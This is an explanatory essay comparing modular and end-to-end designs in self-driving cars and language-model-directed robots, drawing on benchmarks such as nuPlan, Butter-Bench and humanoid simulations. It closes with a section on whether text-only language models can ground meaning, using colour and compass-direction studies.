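Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran closed-loop tests and got a result that seems to favour the old modular approach. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, in which a planner controls the car for 15 seconds at a time. One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that follows the middle of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

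a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the safety margin. The engineer also chooses the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. Take a = 1 m/s², v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 m. With a gap of 20 m the formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s², so the car speeds up gently. With a gap of 5 m it gives 1 − 0.20 − 4 = −3.2 m/s², so the car brakes hard.

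This formula scored 77 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic reacted to the car and 76 when it didn't. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73. The team then extended the formula into a planner that simulates all 15 combinations of five target speeds and three positions in the lane, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. This version scored 92 and 93.

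The team chose among the 15 options with a scoring rule much like the simulator's own, which helped their planner's score. The planner also can't change lanes. More important for the objection, every planner in the test received a detailed map and a perfect list of objects, with their positions, orientations and speeds. The experiment compares ways of planning after the split, so it can't show whether the split makes driving worse. The simulated pedestrians move as real ones did, but they have no faces or phones, so no planner could have gained from information missing from the list. Shakey's rooms likewise contained little that its statements couldn't represent.

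The result counts against a common argument for learned planners, that hand-written rules can't cope with the variety of real traffic. It also gives another reason to distrust open-loop tests. The network that best predicted the human driver's path, with a score of 86, scored only 50 to 54 when it drove. The old formula scored 38 at prediction and drove much better. The leading entries in the 2023 nuPlan competition all combined learned prediction with rule-based corrections, and *Mosaic* (2026) offers a general framework for combining the two.

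### How many examples each approach needs

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua work at Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance systems. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), they argued that dividing a system into meaningful parts can greatly reduce the data it needs.

Their argument is easiest to follow for testing. If a system passes m independent tests in a row, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/m. Showing that a car fails less than once in 100 million encounters therefore takes about 300 million encounters without a failure.

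Now suppose the car hits another vehicle only if the camera misses the vehicle, the radar misses it too, and it is in a dangerous position. Each sensor misses one vehicle in 1,000, and one vehicle in 100 is in a dangerous position. If the three events are independent, the chance of a collision is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000.

A sensor that misses none of 3,000 test vehicles very probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. So a few thousand labelled vehicles can support a claim that would take 300 million encounters to test directly.

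Real failures are rarely fully independent, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow each event to be up to c times as likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all T events happen is then at most cᵀ times the product of their separate probabilities. If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the chance that all three happen is at most about 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸.

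The saving depends on c being small. Suppose wet snow causes half of the camera's misses and blocks the radar at the same time. When the camera misses a vehicle, the radar also misses it at least half the time, so c is at least 500, and the chance of a collision rises to about one in 200,000. To rule this out, engineers would need about three million labelled vehicles to confirm that both sensors miss the same vehicle less than once in a million, which cancels much of the saving.

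Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead use prior knowledge to justify assuming near-independence. For example, they expect a vehicle in a dangerous position to be easier to detect than most because it is close. That seems reasonable, but near-independence is harder to believe when the same snowstorm could impair both sensors.

The saving also comes more from redundancy than from separating perception and planning. One bad stage can spoil a pipeline's result, but a redundant system fails only if every safeguard fails. Two end-to-end networks, one using cameras and one using radar, might give a similar benefit if the car braked whenever either network output a braking command.

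For the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure rates of the parts (doubled, for technical reasons) and then add the chance that the car fails although every part worked. They assume this chance is close to zero, and give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes. But it also includes the case of the woman at the kerb, because the detector located her correctly, the predictor extrapolated her movement correctly, and the planner left enough room for her predicted position. Their argument therefore depends on the interface losing almost nothing that matters, which critics of modules deny.

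More recent theory doesn't favour either approach in general. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers learning a rule that a program applies T times in a row. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on T if the learner sees every intermediate result, but it can grow in proportion to T if the learner sees only the final answer. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules for which learning a single step can take arbitrarily many examples, while learning the final answer takes none because it is the same for every rule. Similarly, a car doesn't need to learn to tell dog breeds apart if it should stop for all dogs.

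### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve use

By 2025, the common description of Waymo as the modular company and Tesla as the end-to-end one was out of date. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its driving model pass each other embeddings, which are learned numbers much like UniAD's queries, and in training the error signal travels back through the whole model. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer in the car checks every path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes from the same disclosures that the two companies' designs have converged.

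Tesla says it went further, replacing more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with a single network. The claim comes from the release notes for a January 2024 test version of its Full Self-Driving software, summarised in 42HOW's *End-to-End*. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, defended the approach in an October 2025 post quoted by the blog qwagrox. He granted that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first, but called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a single network can learn subtle value judgements. One of his examples was a car deciding whether to drive through a large puddle or move briefly into the oncoming lane.

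The British company Wayve (2026) also describes its software as end-to-end, and it does without high-definition maps, which are detailed maps that a company prepares in advance. The three companies differ in much more than architecture. (Lidar, in the table, measures distance with laser pulses.)

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Parts trained together, plus a separate check | One end-to-end network | End-to-end |
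| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras and radar in London, with a forward lidar added on a Nissan prototype |
| High-definition maps | Yes | No | No |
| Human supervisor in the taxi | No | Not in some cars in Austin, according to Tesla | Yes |

Wayve's cars show that sensors and architecture are separate choices. Its network can use lidar, and S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation* describes a Nissan system that combines Wayve's software with Nissan's own lidar-based perception. Tesla could also have built a camera-only car from separate modules. When a car lacks a sensor, information is missing before perception passes anything to planning, so an accident caused by poor visibility is not evidence about how to connect the two.

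Crash records don't settle the matter either. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, and reports that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026. There is less independent evidence. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, written jointly with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than expected from human drivers. A CNN investigation found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic, according to Ziady's *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (2026). In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened investigations into Tesla, over red lights, and Waymo, over stopped school buses. Wayve has little record to examine, since its London service opened in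 September 2026 with human supervisors and authorisation for 15 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

Even complete crash figures wouldn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps, cities and years of experience. A fair test would run the two kinds of software in identical cars on the same streets. Waymo may have done something close to this internally. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. But neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post includes figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its strengths.

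Waymo also uses separate encoders within its model. One combines the sensor data for quick reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to turn round even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive alone. Some of the car's reasoning therefore takes place in a component that acquired much of its knowledge from data other than driving, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning must develop together with the control of movement. However, both encoders feed one decoder, which produces the car's path.

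### Finding the fault

Driving supports a limited version of the objection. Using a list of objects that engineers fix in advance seems to reduce performance, and all three companies have stopped relying on such a list as the only link between perception and planning. But UniAD did better with its stages than without them. Waymo has the longest driverless record of the three, and its system still has recognisable parts, although it trains them together and lets them exchange learned representations.

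Separate parts make it much easier to find out what went wrong. If a modular car hits the woman at the kerb, engineers can look at the object list. If she isn't on it, perception failed; otherwise, they can check the predictor and the planner. They can also rerun the scene with a corrected list, or test the planner on thousands of invented lists without generating camera images. Waymo gives efficient large-scale simulation as one reason for keeping explicit objects. With a network that outputs only steering and speed, engineers can replay the scene but have no intermediate result to check.

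Joint training gives up part of this advantage even when the system still outputs a list, because the planner works from the learned numbers and may not depend on the list. Hu and colleagues show a case in which UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its tracker had missed some objects. That is good for driving, but it means a correct list doesn't guarantee a correct plan, and a mistake in the list may not explain a crash. Retraining can also change every part at once, so earlier tests of the detector may no longer apply.

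Waymo's separate check avoids some of this problem by examining the path itself, whatever the reasons behind it. It rejects a path that breaks a traffic law or a physical limit, or that risks a collision. But the checker depends on a description of the scene, and if that description leaves out the woman's phone, the checker will approve a path that ignores it. Waymo also says that the decoder that generates the paths supplies signals for checking them. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, that pedestrian could therefore be missing from both the path planning and the check. The two safeguards would then fail together far more often than independent ones, as the camera and radar do in wet snow.

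## Robots directed by language models

Waymo's cars use a vision-language model mainly for unusual scenes, but many recent household robots use one for almost every decision. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and a vision-language model also takes images. Such a model has learned that spoons go in the sink and used napkins in the bin before anyone connects it to a robot arm. Engineers therefore start with reasoning and add movement afterwards. They must decide how much information the reasoning and movement parts should exchange, and whether training one should also change the other.

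### Clearing a table

Suppose there is a mug, a spoon and a used napkin on a table, and somebody tells a robot to clear it.

SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google presented in 2022, kept reasoning and movement almost completely separate. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description, such as "find a mug" or "pick up the mug", and a controller to carry it out. A language model estimated how likely each description was as the next step in a task such as clearing a table. Another network used the camera image to estimate each skill's chance of success. The robot multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.

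If the mug is out of reach, the language model might give "pick up the mug" a score of 0.5, but the skill might have only a 0.1 chance of success, for a product of 0.05. "Find a mug" might have a score of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of success, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for the mug first. It then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again.

SayCan's language model received no images. The camera contributed only one number per skill, so the plan could not have accounted for a lit candle in the mug, for example. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of instructions and completed 74%, so most of its failures came from planning errors.

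RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, removed this boundary. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind further trained a vision-language model on recordings of robots, with each movement written as a short string of numbers so that the model could predict it like text. To clear the table, RT-2 outputs the numbers for a small movement towards the mug, receives a new image, and repeats this until it has finished. Because it predicts each movement from the camera image, the candle could in principle affect every one.

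Much of what RT-2 had learned from the web carried over to controlling robots. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had no web training. It could apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object, but its web training added no new kinds of movement to those in the robot recordings.

In 2025, several companies paired a slow reasoning model with a fast movement model. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Figure's Helix. The reasoning model handles planning and social behaviour, and the movement model works out positions for the joints and grippers. For our table, Google's reasoning model might write "pick up the spoon", and a vision-language-action model would carry out the instruction. Helix's reasoning model sends learned numbers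 instead, much like UniAD's queries in driverless cars. The numbers can carry details that nobody would put in a sentence, but an engineer can't read them to find out what went wrong.

### How fast each network can react

The designs also differ in how often they can take new information into account.

| Network | New outputs per second |
|---|---|
| SayCan's language model | One per skill, so often one every several seconds |
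| RT-2, largest version | 1 to 3 |
| π0-FAST, which writes movements as tokens | 1.3 |
| π0, with a separate movement network | 10 |
| Helix, reasoning model | 7 to 9 |
| Helix, movement model | 200 |

(π0 and π0-FAST are vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence.)

A mug knocked off a table 75 cm high hits the floor after √(2 × 0.75/9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds. In that time, Helix's movement model produces 78 outputs, its reasoning model produces about three, and π0-FAST may not produce any.

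A network that writes tokens is slow because it has to run once for every token. One second of movement for an arm with seven joints, divided into 50 steps, takes 350 numbers. π0-FAST compresses these numbers with a technique also used in JPEG image files. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model still needs about 750 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card to write one second of movement.

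Writing movements as tokens can also make them imprecise. Suppose a shoulder joint turns through 180° and the model divides that range into 256 steps. Each step is about 0.7°, which moves a hand 70 cm from the shoulder by almost 9 mm. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) compares this method to controlling your arm by saying aloud which muscles should contract.

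π0 avoids both problems with an action expert, a smaller network that reads the vision-language model's internal features. It has about 300 million weights, while the vision-language model has about 3 billion. It starts from random numbers and, in a few steps, turns all of them together into a second of smooth movement. Helix's movement model is smaller still, with about 80 million weights, while its reasoning model has 7 billion. In January 2026 Figure added a third network for balance, which runs 1,000 times a second.

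One reason to keep the parts separate is that large networks are slow. A robot needs a large network to work out what to do with a candle in a mug, but it also needs a small one that can react fast enough to avoid dropping the mug. Roboticists in the 1990s put a slow planner above fast reactive control for much the same reason.

### Training the arm can damage the reasoning

Physical Intelligence compares the action expert to a motor cortex and notes that brains evolved in the opposite order, with movement first and language last. Adding the action expert late can cause problems. In one of Driess and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to clear 12 objects from a table, putting dishes and cutlery in one container and rubbish in another. When told to pick up a spoon, a robot running π0 ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of rubbish.

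Driess and colleagues think the damage happens during training. An error in the final movement produces corrections to every earlier layer, as in a driverless car trained end to end. But a new action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors provide little information about how the vision-language model should change.

A tiny example shows the problem. Let the vision-language model consist of one weight, w = 1, which is already correct, and let it output the feature z = w. The action expert computes the movement a = u·z. The movement should be 1, so u should be 1 as well, but it happens to start at −0.5. If the training error is L = ½(a − 1)², then

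∂L/∂u = (a − 1)·z = −1.5
∂L/∂w = (a − 1)·u = 0.75.

Training reduces the error by moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of these numbers. With a step size of 0.5, u improves from −0.5 to 0.25, but w falls from 1 to 0.625, although there was nothing wrong with it. In a real model, corrections like this would also change weights the model needs to understand the word "spoon". If the model gets worse at using the words, it may learn to choose its movements from the image alone, which usually works in training because the recordings tend to show the obvious next step.

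The team's remedy, which they call knowledge insulation, treats z as fixed when computing the action expert's corrections. The expert still receives z and learns to use it, so u improves, but the error no longer changes w.

But with blocking alone, the vision-language model doesn't learn about movement. When the team froze that model and trained only the new parts, the robot scored 0%. So they also trained the vision-language model to predict the same movements, represented as tokens, and to answer ordinary questions about images. It already predicted tokens, so this training disrupted it less. After training, the robot uses only the action expert to move, so it stays fast.

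On the table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new system to perform about as well. Each of the new system's steps takes only about 20% more computation. π0-FAST also followed instructions well, but took twice as long as the new system to clear the table.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the block, because the new system's other training also differs from π0's. The fairest comparison is with a version that left out only the block. The version with the block did better at opening a drawer and putting things away in an unfamiliar room. If the block made no difference, luck would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. For folding shirts, the figure was 8%. These results are weak because each system made only ten attempts per task. In other tests, robots trained on ordinary images and text followed instructions well even without the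 block.

The result still counts against the idea that tighter integration is always better, because one part lost an ability it already had when every error could adjust every part. UniAD improved when its stages trained together, but those stages were only for driving, whereas a vision-language model has a lot of other knowledge to lose. But the frozen model's score of 0% supports the objection, because a reasoner that had learned nothing about movement was useless to the controller. The system that worked best passed plenty of information forward and restricted which errors could change the reasoner.

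### Passing the butter

When a robot with hands fails because it drops something, it is hard to tell how good the reasoning was. Sharrock and colleagues at the testing company Andon Labs avoided this problem by using a wheeled robot without hands, built on an iRobot base with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot mapped its surroundings and drove to a chosen point by itself, so a language model only had to select actions such as taking a photo, turning, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message.

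The overall job was to deliver butter to someone in another room. Each model tried each task five times.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Best model on this task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
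| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 0% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | | 95% |

The three human operators didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand, and they controlled the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models. Their success shows that the interface gave enough information to do the tasks, so neither the interface nor the robot can explain why the models did so much worse. The operators' lifelong experience of moving around in homes may have helped them, but people and language models differ in many other ways too.

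Many of the mistakes were spatial. When planning the long route, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 got the 60%, which Sharrock and colleagues put down to luck, because the robot drifted round the corner after several failed attempts. In another task, Claude was turning the robot to get a better look at a bag when it lost track of where it was and gave up. Other mistakes were social. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger only six seconds later.

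The team also found a model driving the robot down stairs. It began to avoid stairs once they told it that the robot had wheels. But Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every limitation of a more complicated robot, and they think models will have to learn their own limits.

Gemini ER 1.5, the only model in the test that Google had tuned for reasoning about physical surroundings, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. The difference could easily be luck. Google didn't reveal which version of Gemini it had tuned, but the model's speed suggests that it was the smaller Flash version, in which case size might explain the difference. The test gives no evidence that the tuning helped, but doesn't rule it out.

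Newer models are better at some of the spatial reasoning. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people, while Google's newer tuned model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, is near the bottom of a list of 34 models. The test involves no robot, so it doesn't show whether today's models would also wait for someone to take the butter.

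### A penguin that left the picture

*Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) tested whether a general model could steer a small wheeled robot without training for the task. After each movement, the robot sent GPT-5.1 a new camera image, and the model replied with a command to drive forwards, reverse or turn. The robot had to find a toy penguin and touch it. It succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg that it had no sensor to feel.

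In one trial, the penguin was slightly to the left, and the robot drove so far forward that the penguin disappeared from the picture. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must now be further to the left and turned the robot that way. In another mission, the robot had to knock the penguin over. It rammed the penguin, backed up, saw that it was still standing, and rammed it again. The robot succeeded fully in only two of five trials of this mission, and in two others it never found the penguin.

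Held thought his passive kittens had failed to learn to predict how their view would change as they moved. GPT-5.1 made this kind of prediction without having practised controlling a robot, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. That is some evidence that written descriptions and pictures can replace such practice, though people, who do have bodies, produced most of that material. Spinelli and Martins tested only one model in a handful of trials, and it made some odd mistakes. For example, after losing sight of the penguin again, it mistook another, distant toy for its target.

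### Unfamiliar rooms

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the best independent measure of how language models handle a robot in unfamiliar rooms. This simulation gives nine models control of a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model writes programs to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. The model practises each task five times and may keep its notes and code. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

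In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Most models played a given melody on a toy piano in most attempts. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded fully in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at adding a number on an abacus. These results fit Moravec's observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines.

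Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it could break. Simulators reproduce cloth and the contact between fingers and objects imperfectly, so some of these failures might not happen with a real robot, and some real difficulties may be missing from the simulation.

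The most informative results from real homes come from Figure, a company that sells robots. It tested Helix 2.5, its 2026 system, in 30 homes not used in its training. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure says the robot completed 56% of the tasks. Nobody has independently checked this, and a household would want a much higher success rate.

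HomeBody, a university project, returns to a design like SayCan's. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how researchers at Stanford and Caltech had GPT-6 Astra direct a humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot first explores the room and builds a digital copy of it, which serves as its memory. Astra then selects from five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and a laptop computes the arm's path. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another and, if necessary, requests a new plan from Astra. The design also resembles Shakey's, but HomeBody can work in an ordinary kitchen. So far, the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

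### Is the split to blame?

The best evidence about movement data comes from Figure, which trained one version of Helix 2.5 on a large collection of recordings of human behaviour before training it on robot tasks, and an otherwise comparable version without the recordings. The version trained on the recordings completed 56% of the tasks in unfamiliar homes, and the other completed 9%. The design stayed the same, so if these figures hold up, much of the failure in such homes comes from a lack of suitable data. The recordings probably also taught the model what a tidy room looks like, so some of the gain may not come from better movement.

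Different kinds of model also fail at different things. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra did very well when a task required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise tasks, such as inserting tubes into a rack (Understanding Robots, *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*). The strongest specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, as one would expect if each model is good at whatever its training data covered. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but adding a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first.

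Other comparisons keep the model the same and change how it controls the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used GPT-6 Astra to direct a two-armed robot. When Astra chose ready-made motions from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the movements directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, on which a conventional control program reached 30%. This favours the objection, because closer contact between reasoning and movement helped a great deal. But Toropov's company, Toloka, sells AI training data, and one would want an independent team to repeat the test. (A more colourful example appears in Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, where Astra paints the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, but a successful painting gives no failure rate.)

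A poor interface can also be improved without merging the parts. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the non-profit Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. New controls let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in one answer. The same model then succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of four minutes, while communicating with the arms less often.

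Hardware causes some failures. HomeBody's finger motors overheat during long use, and a touch sensor might have helped the robot that got stuck on its way to the penguin. But the simulated humanoid, whose motors don't overheat, still couldn't load a washing machine. Its three-fingered hands may be badly suited to laundry, or the models may not know how to use them. To find out, Artificial Analysis would need to let a person control the same hands.

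Scarce movement data therefore seems to be the main reason robots handle unfamiliar objects badly, and clumsy interfaces make the problem worse. The evidence doesn't show that separating reasoning from movement would still matter with plentiful data and a good interface. Butter-Bench shows that some failures have a different cause, since its models reasoned badly about space and people even though the robot didn't need hands.

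To separate the causes, an experimenter could train four systems for one kind of robot. The experimenter would train the reasoner and the controller separately in two of them and together in the other two, adding enough ordinary images and text to the joint training that the reasoner didn't forget what it knew. In each pair, one system would get a small set of movement recordings and the other a set ten times as large. A person would also operate the same robot directly, seeing only through its cameras and moving only its joints. The four systems and the person would attempt the same tasks in the same unfamiliar homes.

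The results might look like one of these rows, which use invented success rates:

| Main cause of failure | Separate, little data | Separate, much data | Together, little data | Together, much data | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| The split | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| The hardware | 20% | 22% | 21% | 23% | 25% |

Real results would probably be mixed. If the objection is right, training together should keep its advantage when there is plenty of data. If the advantage disappears, training together only reduced the number of recordings needed. The experimenter should also have someone operate the robot using only the commands available to the separate reasoner, as in Butter-Bench. If that person does much worse than the one who controls the joints directly, the interface is too narrow, and a better reasoner won't fix it.

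## Language models that learn without a body

GPT-6 Astra could reason before anyone connected it to a robot arm, so models like it are the best available test of premise 3, the claim that any general intelligence must get from a body what animals get from theirs. A defender of the premise can deny that these models understand anything, or argue that they have had the use of a body because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from.

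### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have a meaning of their own, beyond the meaning that its users read into them. He gave the example of someone who speaks no Chinese and has only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every character they look up is defined by more characters they don't understand.

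Harnad thought the task was difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought the task was impossible for someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language, which he considered the real situation of a program that only manipulates symbols.

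Defenders of such programs usually replied that reasoning is a self-contained module, and that engineers need only connect it to cameras and other devices for its symbols to refer to things. Harnad answered that this badly underestimates how much work it takes to connect symbols to things, because telling horses apart from everything else a camera might show is a large part of what a mind does. If every word in the Chinese dictionary were already connected to the right things, a reader would hardly need the definitions.

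Harnad proposed building symbols from the senses upwards. A system would first form copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which would let it judge how alike two objects look. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and stones, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once it had learned "stripes" the same way, it could learn new words from descriptions. If it was told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it saw. Harnad argued that such a system would have no separate symbolic module, because what it did with the word "horse" would depend on what it had learned from seeing horses.

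This version of the objection is mainly about perception, since learning to recognise a zebra in this way requires sight but not movement. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that Harnad was criticising only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection by learning the features. Today's language models are neural networks, but one trained on text alone still seems able to connect words only to other words, as a dictionary does.

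### What writers leave in their text

One reply is that a large collection of writing contains much more information than a dictionary. People write about what they have seen, heard and handled, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on patterns in the world. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that some properties of geographical maps can be recovered from how often words occur together. If people mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones, a program can use counts of these mentions to reconstruct a rough map, even if nobody has written down the distances between the towns.

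But rotating or flipping such a map leaves all its distances unchanged, so the counts can't determine which edge is north. Reading that the sun rises in the east helps a reader orient the map only if they can find the sun.

A learner might not need many of these fixed points. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words somebody must already know in order to learn the rest from definitions. Take a dictionary with five entries, and ignore any word that has no entry of its own:

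- zebra: a horse with stripes
- horse: an animal that people ride
- ride: to sit on a horse
- stripe: a long line
- line: a long stripe

"Horse" and "ride" form a circle because each is defined using the other, and so do "stripe" and "line". Someone who knows "horse" and "stripe" can work out the other three words, but knowing only "zebra" doesn't help with the rest, because no other entry uses it. In any dictionary, the learner has to know at least one word in every circle, but this may require far fewer words than the dictionary contains.

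In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) doubt that meaning depends so heavily on connections between words and things, and argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. On this view, a model that has learned how "horse" relates to "ride", "stable" and "zebra" has captured an important part of what the word means, even though it has never encountered a horse. Harnad still disagrees, but he accepts that the success of these models needs explaining. In *Language writ large*, which he wrote as a dialogue with ChatGPT, he maintains that the models completely lack the connection between words and things that people have, but suggests that constraints inherent in language on a very large scale might produce some of their apparent understanding.

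In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick treats the philosophical question as open and looks for a measurable difference between a model that has only read about something and a system that has perceived it. If their concepts match, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for such questions.

### Colour words and compass points

Colour suits this kind of test because researchers have measured how people see it. In the CIELAB system, every colour is a point with three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look.

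*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared these distances with how three text-only models represent colour words. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words that it treats alike get similar lists. The team put 18 common colour words into the same sentences, such as "the skirt is red", so that only the colour varied. For each model, they then ranked the pairs of colours by similarity, once using CIELAB and once using the model's numbers, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

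Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of comparisons. Suppose people rank red and orange as most alike, then orange and green, then red and green. If a model's ranking swaps the last two pairs, the two rankings agree on two of the three comparisons and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

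BERT, a widely used model of the time, averaged 0.19 across its layers, and its best layer reached 0.24. The match was weak but unlikely to be due to chance, and it disappeared when the team shuffled the colours.

The team got more impressive results when they tried to predict the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour samples from a model's numbers for colour words. For BERT, the share of variance explained, minus the share explained with scrambled colours, was about 0.75. However, they represented each sample by a mixture of the words that 51 people had used to name it, so samples with similar names got similar numbers whatever the model had learned about the words. Counting which words appear next to colour words gave 0.72, and a random code for each colour word might have done quite well too. The weak match between the rankings is better evidence that text carries some of the structure of colour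 vision.

The match was also uneven, with warm colours fitting better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. If that is the explanation, a model learns about perception only to the extent that writers think it worth describing.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few fixed points are enough. They drew small maps as text grids of 0s with a single 1, and labelled each grid with the position of the 1. If the 1 was at the top, the label might be "north". After showing a model a series of labelled grids, they gave it a new one to label. In the harder version, the right answer was a word it had seen no example of, such as "south".

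A model might pass because its training data included similar grids from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the labels by 90 degrees. If the top is "east" and the right-hand side is "south", the bottom must be "west". A model that relies on ordinary maps from its training data will answer "south", but one that uses the relations between the words can still answer correctly. They also tried assigning the labels at random, which made the relations useless. They ran the same tests with colours, replacing the grid with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour.

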